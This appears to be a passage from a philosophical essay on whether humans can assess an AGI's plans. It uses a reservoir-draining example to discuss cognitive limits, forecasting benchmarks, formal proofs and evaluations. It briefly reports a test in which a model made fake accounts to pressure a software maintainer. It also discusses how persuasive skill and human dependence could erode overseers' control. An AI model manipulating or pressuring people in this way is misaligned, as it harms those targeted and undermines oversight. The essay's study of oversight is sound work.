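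### What the memory experiments measure

Fly says that the limits on human cognition create measurable boundaries. One of the two figures it cites in support is the psychologist Nelson Cowan's 2001 estimate that people can hold about four chunks in working memory, the small store for what they are thinking about at the moment.

A chunk is anything a person has learned to treat as one unit. The letters of the word "famine" are six chunks for a child learning the alphabet and one for a fluent reader. A limit on the number of chunks therefore doesn't limit how much each can stand for. In *Awareness as the heart of working memory*, Allen, Baddeley and Hitch describe a model that links working memory to long-term memory and includes a short-term store with limited capacity that binds information together. This is how a lawyer can think about four statutes at once, each with hundreds of clauses.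 Learning the statutes takes years, so the limit slows understanding down. It would rule out an idea only if someone had to consider more than four of its parts together and no amount of learning could merge any of them.

The second figure concerns moral choices. Fly reports that in a 2024 study of decisions in autonomous driving, by Singh and colleagues, limits on working memory under time pressure cut utilitarian choices, which save more people at the cost of fewer, from 92.77% to 70.08%. Most choices were still utilitarian, and there is no sign that the people who made the others couldn't grasp the idea of saving more lives. *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure* describes an online experiment in which 61 people watched a simulated self-driving vehicle and had between one and three seconds to intervene, yet still avoided the group of five pedestrians.

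Other experiments find much smaller effects or none. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* compared 543 people who answered moral dilemmas under time pressure with 559 who had to wait before answering. The hurried group made utilitarian judgements in 48.6% of dilemmas and the other group in 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it ran in the opposite direction from Fly's figures. A second experiment, with 311 people, found that an extra mental task had no significant effect. Fly cites *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* as evidence that such tasks alter moral judgements, but that paper describes their influence on dilemmas of this kind as still debated.

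Fly also cites a meta-analysis as evidence that cognitive manipulations "consistently affect moral judgments", while allowing that the effects may be smaller than researchers first thought. The meta-analysis, which covers 68 studies with about 14,000 participants, is weak support for "consistently". Its pooled effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the predicted direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12, and the effect disappeared after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished.

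Many of these experiments test the dual-process theory of moral judgement, which holds that people have quick intuitions against doing harm and need slower reasoning to override them when harming one person would save several. In one well-known experiment, people read dilemmas while watching for fives in a stream of digits. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* recounts that the extra task slowed utilitarian judgements, as the theory predicted. If people reach the same judgement a little later, they already had the concepts for it. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017) presents evidence that even people who refuse to sacrifice one person for several are intuitively sensitive to the case for doing so.

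Fly treats a fall in utilitarian choices as impaired moral reasoning, but a deontologist would not. The fall could also come from a reluctance to act, since the utilitarian option usually requires action. More thought does not always make people more sensitive to consequences, either. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to norms, and Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, notes that their sensitivity to consequences stayed the same. If norms were only a shortcut for overloaded minds, one would expect people to rely on them less when they think harder. A defender of Fly could answer that even careful human thought uses compressed concepts, so these people were just applying their shortcuts more thoroughly.

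Even if the effect of mental load were large and reliable, it wouldn't show a boundary between kinds of mind, because the same person can follow the reasoning once the load is gone. Differences between people don't show one either. In *Who Shalt Not Kill?*, subjects judged 24 dilemmas about killing one person to save others. Those with more working memory found certain kinds of killing more appropriate and judged more consistently, but the others could presumably have understood those subjects' reasons, even if they disagreed.

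To show that a boundary exists, researchers would have to find an idea that learners cannot grasp, however much time they have and however well they are taught. Researchers can run this test on animals because they themselves know the idea the animals fail to learn. Fly admits that people could hardly run it on themselves, since they would have to identify moral considerations beyond their own comprehension. They could test the narrower claim that a particular AI concept is teachable, as researchers did with the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas.

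### Closed questions and universal explainers

Philosophers have argued about whether human understanding has permanent limits. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and humans can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason to think that humans can grasp everything.

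McGinn argued that humans can't grasp the property of the brain that produces consciousness. People learn about their experiences through introspection and about the brain through observation, but neither method shows them both. Any theory they devise to explain what they observe in the brain will introduce only more physical concepts. He concluded that people cannot form a concept that would connect the brain to experience, although the connection is natural and a different kind of mind might understand it.

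If McGinn is right that people can't know how matter produces experience, they may also be unable to tell which unfamiliar systems can suffer. An AGI that did know might recognize suffering that people miss. It could tell people that a certain system suffers, and they would understand the claim because suffering is familiar to them, but they would lack the reasons for believing it. People can therefore miss a moral consideration because they are unable to grasp a fact, even if they have the moral concepts needed to describe it.

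The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which lie beyond human capacities. A rat can learn a complicated maze, but not one in which it must turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky expects humans to have similar limits because of their biology. Children learn a language from scattered examples because their minds are built to consider only certain kinds of grammar, and the same structure keeps them from naturally learning other kinds. A mind without such limits would have nothing to guide it and would learn very little. Humans therefore probably have some limits, but this argument doesn't show where they are. An AGI would have its own structure and presumably its own limits.

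The comparison with rats may also exaggerate the case. A rat can't wonder what a prime number is, but people can ask how the brain produces experience, write the question down and work on it for centuries. However, being able to state a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it, and people can't ask about a particular option that nobody has conceived.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. His argument starts from the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation and human brains are universal in this sense, then a cleverer being can differ from people only in speed and memory, both of which people can increase with computers. Deutsch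 thinks a world that other beings could understand but humans never could would be equivalent to a supernatural one.

If this is right, every superhuman mind has only what Vinge called weak superhumanity. The difficult step is from running a program to understanding something. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives sensible answers without understanding any Chinese. A clerk with enough paper could carry out every step of the AGI's reasoning about the reservoirs in the same way and have no idea why the villages must go. Deutsch can reply that understanding is also a program, which the clerk's own brain could run if it had the memory. But if most of that memory is in filing cabinets, it is unclear that the clerk is the one who understands. The disagreement is over whether people can break every explanation into parts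 that fit in a human head and then put them together there.

### Never, or too late

Some of this dispute matters less to the water ministry than it seems to. Let T be the time that the best available team of people would need to understand an explanation, and D the time left before someone has to act on it. "No human could understand this" means that T is infinite. "No human could understand this in time" means only that

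D < T < ∞

McGinn holds that T is infinite for at least one theory, while Deutsch holds that it is finite for every explanation. Both can accept that T is longer than D for the reservoir plan.

Suppose the plan rests on ten million inferences and a hydrologist can check one a minute. Working 2,000 hours a year, she would check 120,000 a year and need about 83 years to check them all. A hundred hydrologists could finish in ten months, but each would have seen only 1% of the reasoning, and someone would still have to work out how the hundred parts fit together. Even if humans could understand everything in the plan, the famine would come before they had finished checking it.

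A ministry that is merely too slow can postpone the decision, which makes D longer, or train people in advance and use better tools, which makes T shorter. It can also ask the AGI for a shorter explanation. Deutsch's argument doesn't show that every good plan has one, but the AGI might find a slightly worse plan with a far simpler justification, and the ministry could reasonably prefer it. If humans can't grasp the necessary concepts at all, postponement and training won't help, but asking for a plan that people can understand still might.

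Outside observers may find it hard to tell which situation they are in, since a century of failure is compatible with both. Conitzer suggests that quantum physics is near the limit of what people can comprehend, because a century of work has brought little progress towards a good intuitive understanding of it. Yet physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions, and engineers use it to build devices. Calculating with a theory, explaining why it works and understanding it intuitively are different achievements, and the ministry could manage without intuitive understanding.

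Lu gives a more hopeful example from the board game Go. Professional players began to study and adopt moves first found by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best of them, so humans could learn at least those moves. Lu uses the case to explain when it would make sense to say that an AI has its own ethics. One sign would be that it handles new moral cases in new ways, and another would be that people can learn from what it does. An ethics that no human could learn would lack the second sign, and people might then be unable to tell a profound moral insight from a malfunction.

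### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The comparison with ants ranks ants, humans and superintelligence on a single scale of intelligence. The writer Kevin Kelly objected in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter overall.

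The objection is that the ranking of two minds can depend on how much each ability counts. Suppose mind A has scores a₁, …, aₙ on n abilities and mind B has scores b₁, …, bₙ. Without weighting the abilities, we can rank A above B only if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every ability and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one. If A is better at predicting floods and B is better at calming a frightened crowd, neither ranks above the other. Weights would produce a ranking, but different weights could reverse it.

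Defenders of the single scale can reply that a superintelligence is, by definition, far ahead of people in virtually every domain, so nearly any choice of weights would rank it above them. That follows from the definition, but whether anyone will build a superintelligence is a separate question. Conitzer points out that an AI could be dangerous if it were vastly better than people at some things and still worse at others, and that people may face an AI like this before anyone can build a superintelligence.

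The objection weakens the comparison of humans to ants more than it weakens the argument about the reservoirs. A gap in one domain is enough to leave the ministry unable to assess the plan if the plan depends on that domain. Understanding another domain, such as poetry, better than the AGI does would not help the hydrologists much.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes a more radical objection, specifically about language models. On this view, calling them generally intelligent is a category mistake because it attributes to them properties that exist only within human practices. An output can count as correct or justified only if someone can assess it and answer for it, and only the people who receive it do so. Greater capability would not change this. An argument that no human could ever assess would therefore not count as a reason, however useful the plan it supported.

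If Fenoglio is right, the ministry should ask who will be responsible for acting on the system's output, instead of wondering whether the system has moral insights that the ministry lacks. But this doesn't make the output easier to assess, because a plan can have effects that nobody at the ministry can conceive, whether or not the system that produced it understands anything.

If there are several scales, an AI could also fall short of humans on some of them. Conitzer describes a possible AI that far surpasses people intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human. It would resemble the scientist in a well-known philosophical example who knows all the science of colour but has spent her whole life in black-and-white surroundings and has never seen red. Such a system might forecast rents, illnesses and deaths among the forty thousand people it wants to move from the river plain,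 and still not know what losing a home is like. They could try to tell it, but Conitzer leaves open whether anything they said would be enough.

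## How large the cognitive and practical gaps are today

In late 2026, AI systems have uneven abilities, roughly as Conitzer imagined. They have settled mathematical questions that people had worked on for decades, but they often misjudge which of two research proposals is better. The four-step argument depends on several abilities, and researchers have measured some of them far better than others.

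### Forecasting contests

Step 1 is the claim that an AGI foresees consequences that humans cannot. The most direct test is to ask people and AI systems the same questions about the near future, then compare their forecasts with what happens. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts of public events, does this in regular tournaments. According to Metaculus, ten professional forecasters competed with automated ones, or bots, on 99 questions in the spring 2026 round. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by March.

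The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. It then combined each side's answers into a team forecast.

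The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it probability b and the professionals gave it p, the bots' score is

100 × ln(b/p)

A tie scores zero, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average scores for six rounds. For an outcome to which the professionals gave 60%, the last column below shows the probability the bots would have given if the gap on that question matched that round's average.

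| Round | Bots' average score | Bots' probability where professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

A year before the spring 2026 round, the professionals led the bots by 20 points per question, and by the summer they led by 0.26. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

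*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Agence France-Presse, 2026) reports that AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reproduces the standings from a few weeks before the end, when a bot was first and people were second and third. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds such bots, had written a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. The win is weaker evidence than the team comparison, because luck strongly affects who comes first among many closely matched entrants.

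Another benchmark, ForecastBench, gives a better idea of how well humans and AI systems forecast in absolute terms. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 50. Ordinary people average 62.8. "Superforecasters", people with exceptional records, typically score 68.9, and the best specialised AI system scores 68.8. Both scores are closer to that of someone who always answers 50% than to a perfect score.

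It is unclear how many of the missing 31 points a better forecaster could gain. Step 1 is true only if the answer is most of them, in which case AI systems may soon outperform people by a wide margin. If the points were mostly lost to accidents that nobody could foresee, the best people are already near the limit and an AGI could do little better.

The comparison with superforecasters has weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, and it has to adjust statistically because the AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but both complaints are fair.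 The Metaculus rounds avoid both problems and also ended close to parity.

Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be taking their forecasts from prediction markets. When the organisers showed GPT-4.5, an older model, the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A system that the *Financial Times* tested on US interest-rate decisions also relied on market prices, and it did about as well as the market. A system that repeats the market's estimate can match good forecasters without predicting anything they missed. Newer systems may do more than copy the market. One from Cassi AI now ranks above the superforecasters' median even on questions that come from prediction markets, though the Forecasting Research Institute can't yet distinguish its overall accuracy from theirs.

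These questions resolve within months, but the famine that concerns the water ministry is forty years away. The ministry also needs to know what draining the reservoirs would change, which is harder to forecast than what will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains the difference using elections and the economy, and it applies to reservoirs too. A conditional forecast estimates the chance of famine given that a government drains its reservoirs. But governments may drain reservoirs because they already expect trouble, and then draining and famine will be correlated even if draining makes famine less likely.

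To estimate the effect of draining itself, a forecaster can list the background conditions z, forecast the chance of famine under each, and take the average weighted by how likely each one is:

Σ P(F | D, z) × P(z)

The forecaster then does the same for leaving the reservoirs full and compares the two results. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 (2^10) combinations, which are far too many for a panel of people to assess, but an AI system can assess them with little compute. The method can still give the wrong answer if the list omits an important condition, and neither people nor an AGI can list a condition they are unaware of.

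Around 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its experts told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and think the systems still trail the top superforecasters. Nobody has yet studied how well the causal method works. The institute is experimenting with *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

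Human and AI forecasters also struggle when there are few precedents. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. One such surprise proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. An AGI making a forty-year forecast would have to account for decades of technological change that it was helping to cause.

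### Proofs that nobody has to understand

AI systems have gone furthest beyond what people had found in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project (2026), in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, about 45% of the papers (roughly 325) have computer-checkable proof code. Someone would have to check the other 400 or so by reading them.

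Lean is a language for writing mathematics in full detail. A Lean proof must state every definition and inference explicitly enough for a small program to check each step against a fixed list of rules. The program accepts the inference from "every river in this basin floods in spring" and "the Orla is a river in this basin" to "the Orla floods in spring". It would accept the same inference with nonsense words in place of "river" and "flood". It would reject a proof with a sign error if the formal version includes the faulty step.

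A mathematician who trusts the checker can therefore read the definitions and the theorem, skip the million lines in between, and know that the theorem is true. In the usual notation, the checker establishes

Γ ⊢ φ

which means that the conclusion φ follows from the assumptions Γ. A reader still has to find out what is in Γ and whether φ is the statement anyone wanted to prove.

A formal proof can pass a computer check without proving the intended result. *Automation Without Understanding* describes two attempts to formalize a proof after an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. Erdős had proposed an upper limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most experts had believed him for eighty years. One team set an automated system to write the disproof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean's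 library lacked the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Another team succeeded, but only by assuming the two deepest results that the proof uses. Their version states these assumptions explicitly, and it is useful to anyone who already accepts them.

Nine mathematicians also verified the original argument and rewrote it so that others could follow it. A full formal proof would give at least as much certainty, but their version let other people use the ideas elsewhere. The ministry may not need this kind of understanding. If a checker could certify that draining the reservoirs was right, officials could act on the certificate, much as passengers board aircraft without studying aerodynamics.

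No checker can do this for the reservoir plan, because only part of the plan is deduction. If the AGI wrote out all ten million inferences in a formal language, a computer could quickly confirm that the famine forecast follows from the assumptions about rainfall, soil and migration. But testing those assumptions requires observations, some of which can't be made for decades. The plan also makes an assumption about how much the loss of the villages counts against a famine that may never come. People disagree about that, and more data will not settle it. Finally, somebody has to decide whether "secure the water supply" expresses what the country wants.

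A philosopher might respond by adding the moral assumptions to Γ. The checker could then confirm that the plan follows from, say, the principle that a death in forty years matters exactly as much as a death today. It would also accept the opposite recommendation if that followed from a different principle. This would still be useful, because the ministry could see exactly which principles the plan depends on and might find that it rejects one of them. *Automation Without Understanding* similarly recommends requiring AI systems to put the claims on which a serious decision depends into machine-checkable form. Humans would still have to judge a few principles, but that is far more manageable than judging ten million inferences.

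People can cope with reasoning they didn't produce by checking the result or by learning from the reasoning. In the AlphaZero study (Schut et al., *PNAS*, 2025), four grandmasters found more of the program's moves after studying its calculations. This is evidence against the stronger reading of step 1, on which people could not recognise the merits of an AGI's options even after a patient explanation. But the researchers selected the ideas partly for being teachable, dropping any that a less well-trained version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. The study therefore shows that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but it can't show how much.

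People also need suitable concepts to interpret how a machine works. Researchers analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers on a circle, as a clock does with hours, and found that it used Fourier transforms, a standard way of describing waves. *Automation Without Understanding* points out that they could decode the network only because they recognised the mathematics. To someone with less training, its reasoning might have looked incomprehensible rather than merely opaque.

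### Judgement without an answer key

AI systems look much less superhuman on tasks with no definite answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model reached the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

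Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement more narrowly by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with the paper's estimate of 77% for people. If each pair counts once, guessing would give 50% with a standard error of about 5 points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

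The evaluation group METR has found similar weaknesses. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That result is the most relevant to step 4, since weighing a moral case involves the same kind of assessment.

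People set the standard in all these tests, which limits what can be learned from them. If an AI system judged research proposals better than the experts do, its disagreements with them would count as mistakes, so a system far better than people might get the same low score as one that is worse. But the models Epoch observed reused old ideas and settled for a first attempt, so a believer in radical asymmetry would struggle to argue from low scores that models already have deeper insight than their graders. Researchers could avoid this problem by scoring judgements against how the proposed research later turned out, though this takes years.

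Training probably contributes to this unevenness. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. An automatic check can supply the reward in mathematics and programming, but not in policy or philosophy. Epoch AI looked for signs that AI progress had sped up and found them mainly in mathematics and programming. If this pattern lasts, the lack of an automatic check will affect both the ministry, which can't verify the reservoir plan, and the AGI's developers, who will have no easy way to train it to make good plans. Training it on human approval instead might mainly teach it to write plans that officials like.

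Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly. Todd argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that skills from mathematics and coding carry over to them. Slow or partial checks can also still be useful. Todd may be right that the gap will close, but if AI passes the best human judges on such tasks, people will find this much harder to recognize than they did in chess.

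### How skill becomes power

Step 2 of the argument concerns what an AGI could do and whether people could stop it. The best-known measure of what AI systems can do by themselves is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, then finding the length of task that a model completes half the time. They fit a curve that amounts to

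P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. With β set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete nine in ten tasks that take a person three hours, but only about one in ten that take six working weeks.

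A 27-hour horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, not how far into the future it can see, so it is relevant to step 2 and barely relevant to step 1. It is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system with this horizon fails at half of all 27-hour jobs, and few clients would keep hiring a contractor with that failure rate.

Measuring long tasks takes a lot of human work. In January 2026, METR raised its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still a small sample (METR, 2026). Timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work. Evaluators therefore know least about the tasks at the limit of the newest models' abilities, which matter most for keeping control of AI.

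Several further advantages turn skill at tasks into power, and the simplest is speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological change happening in ten years while people think no faster than they do now. This would be like living through a normal century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if the Americans had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course. In the water case, if a public inquiry takes six months and the AGI revises its plan every week, the inquiry will report on a plan that is about 26 versions out of date, unless the ministry forbids revisions during the inquiry.

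Copying lets one skilled system do many jobs at once. OpenAI's model received about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). No university could put an expert on 4,000 problems in the same month. But copies help less when the task is to answer one question well, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

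σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors of the AGI's copies have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the forecasts of even a million copies removes only a fifth of the variance. The copies could all agree on the reservoir plan and all be wrong for the same reason. Adding worse forecasters can also lower a team's score. Wilson reports that in the summer Metaculus round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the top ten bots scored −0.26 as a team.

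Dividing the work can bring gains that repeating it cannot. Cassi AI's forecaster breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects estimates from several models and has another model check their reasoning. According to Metaculus, its best single-prompt bot placed second out of 96 entrants in a mid-2025 forecasting contest, but by spring 2026 the best such bot placed eighteenth out of 173, as more elaborate systems overtook it. Copies of an AI with the same goal would also not need to bargain over budgets or credit, as government departments do. That could make them very hard for a ministry to outmanoeuvre, but forecasting contests are poor evidence of this because no opponent is trying to stop the bots.

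The last way an AI system could gain power is through human dependence, which doesn't require the system to seek power. *Automation Without Understanding* warns that a model may be right often enough to become indispensable. It compares mathematicians to the engineers who understand water chemistry and stay on at an automated treatment plant in case it fails. American universities are training fewer mathematicians. In 2026 George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. If the ministry's hydrologists retire and nobody replaces them, officials may still have the legal power to switch off the AGI long after they can no longer run the reservoirs without it.

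Harford notes that forecasting is useful partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation. Officials who are given a completed forecast miss these benefits, even if it is better than the one they would have made.

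Outside evaluators already depend on the companies they examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to examine how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Its main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Outsiders can't check that evidence because it is a commercial secret, so this is a case of opacity that a law could remove.

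### Persuading the people in charge

An AGI that can persuade people can get things done without direct control over machines or money. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results support step 2 more directly than time horizons do, because the outcome was a change in what people believed or did.

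Covert persuasion worked far less well than open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, the researchers had a chatbot argue against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

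A chatbot that slips its opinions into conversations about other things seems unlikely to take over a country's politics, at least with methods like these. But in the water case, the ministry has asked the AGI for advice, so it will argue for the plan openly and at length, which is the kind of persuasion that worked. Officials do have opponents, colleagues and time to reconsider, which a participant in a single conversation mostly lacks. The more serious difficulty is that persuasive skill could work equally well for a good plan and a bad one, in which case the officials' growing confidence would not be evidence that the plan is good.

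### What evidence of radical asymmetry would look like

Rost calls an asymmetry radical once overseers can no longer assess the more capable party well enough by themselves. A high forecasting score doesn't establish this. An AI could assign twice the probability that professionals do to what actually happens, averaging about +69 on the Metaculus scale, and people could still confirm its success as each question resolved. The gap would be large but bounded, at least for questions that resolve soon.

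To test forecasts over decades, researchers could train a system only on texts written before, say, 1980 and ask it to predict the next forty years. They would have to keep later material out of the training data. If the system's forecasts were far more accurate than those people made at the time, this would be the first direct support for step 1 over the timescale that matters to the ministry. If they were no better, this would suggest that forecasting decades ahead is hard for everyone, though a more capable system might still succeed.

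Teaching experiments could test the stronger claim about comprehension. Researchers would take ideas from an AI system without first removing those that seem hard to teach, give experts months instead of hours to learn them, and compare those experts with others who had only practised. If the trained group's results stopped improving while the AI's ideas kept working, that would be some evidence that humans can't understand the ideas, though a better teacher might still get through. To test practical dependence, the ministry could hold drills in which it switched the AGI off for a week without warning. It could then see whether its staff could run the reservoirs and whether any other system had come to depend on the AGI without anyone noticing.

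The most informative test would measure whether experts can still catch mistakes. Experimenters could give the ministry's staff pairs of plans, plant a serious flaw in one plan of each pair, and ask them to identify the flawed one using any tools they liked. The experimenters would need about 200 pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing a 60% detection rate from guessing. If the staff's detection rate fell towards 50% as the AI systems that wrote the plans grew more capable, and stayed there when the staff had more time and better tools, that would be strong evidence of radical asymmetry for plans of that kind.

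People can only plant flaws that they can think of, so success on this test would not rule out stranger ones. Simulated worlds such as *Freeciv* partly solve this problem, because everyone can see a bad plan fail there, even if nobody understands why. For now, METR's staff can recognise that an AI-designed evaluation is useless, and Epoch's can grade a model's research, so the asymmetry in those jobs is still limited. The ministry couldn't learn as much from its experts finding nothing wrong with the AGI's plans, because they would report the same thing whether the plans were sound or they had lost the ability to tell.

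## Moral reasoning when consequences cannot be foreseen

The ministry may never find out whether its experts can still judge the AGI's plans, but it has to decide about the reservoirs anyway. According to step 4 of the argument, people can't make such decisions competently. Whether that is true depends partly on whether a decision is right because of the results it will actually have or because of how well it fits the evidence people have when they make it.

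### A doctor with three drugs

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which the two come apart, and Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, uses it to examine what "ought" means. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and Jill can't find out which is which. Jackson's case has no numbers, but suppose that relief is certain and worth 60, a cure is worth 100 and death is worth −1,000. The expected value of a drug is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For Jill, B and C are equally likely to be the cure, so the expected value of either is

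0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450

Jill should clearly give A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

Objectivists hold that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, including those they don't know, so they must say that Jill ought to give whichever drug is the cure. They can add that nobody should blame her for giving A. Kiesewetter replies that this doesn't explain how Jill could decide on A. She knows that A isn't what she objectively ought to give, so trying to do what she objectively ought would mean gambling with John's life. Kiesewetter concludes that the "ought" people use when deciding what to do depends on the evidence available to them.

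The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), finds both senses of "ought" useful. The objective "ought" refers to what an ideal observer would advise and hope for, and the subjective "ought" refers to the wisest choice given the evidence. Both are useful here because an AGI might come much closer than Jill to being an ideal observer.

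Suppose an AGI runs the clinic and is 99.9% sure that B is the cure. For the AGI, B is worth

0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 98.9

so it should give B. On Jill's evidence, the same act is a coin toss with John's life. A nurse who watches the AGI reach for B can't tell whether it knows something or is being reckless, and John's recovery would hardly help, since a coin toss would also cure half of all patients.

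A long series of patients would help more. Choosing by coin toss would cure ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries. But the more likely danger is an AGI that is 99.9% sure and right only 90% of the time. B is then worth −10, which is worse than A, yet this AGI would cure ten patients in a row 35% of the time. The nurse would have to see 44 cures in a row before the chance of such an AGI producing them fell to about one in a hundred. The ministry can't run this kind of test, because it has one river plain and gets one result, in forty years.

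The AGI could also tell Jill to give B and leave the decision to her. According to Kiesewetter, what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she will have when she acts, which will include this advice. If it depended on her evidence before the advice, which favours A, the AGI's excellent advice would seem to be false. Jill doesn't need to be as sure as the AGI is. With these numbers, she should give B if she is more than about 96.4% sure that the AGI is right.

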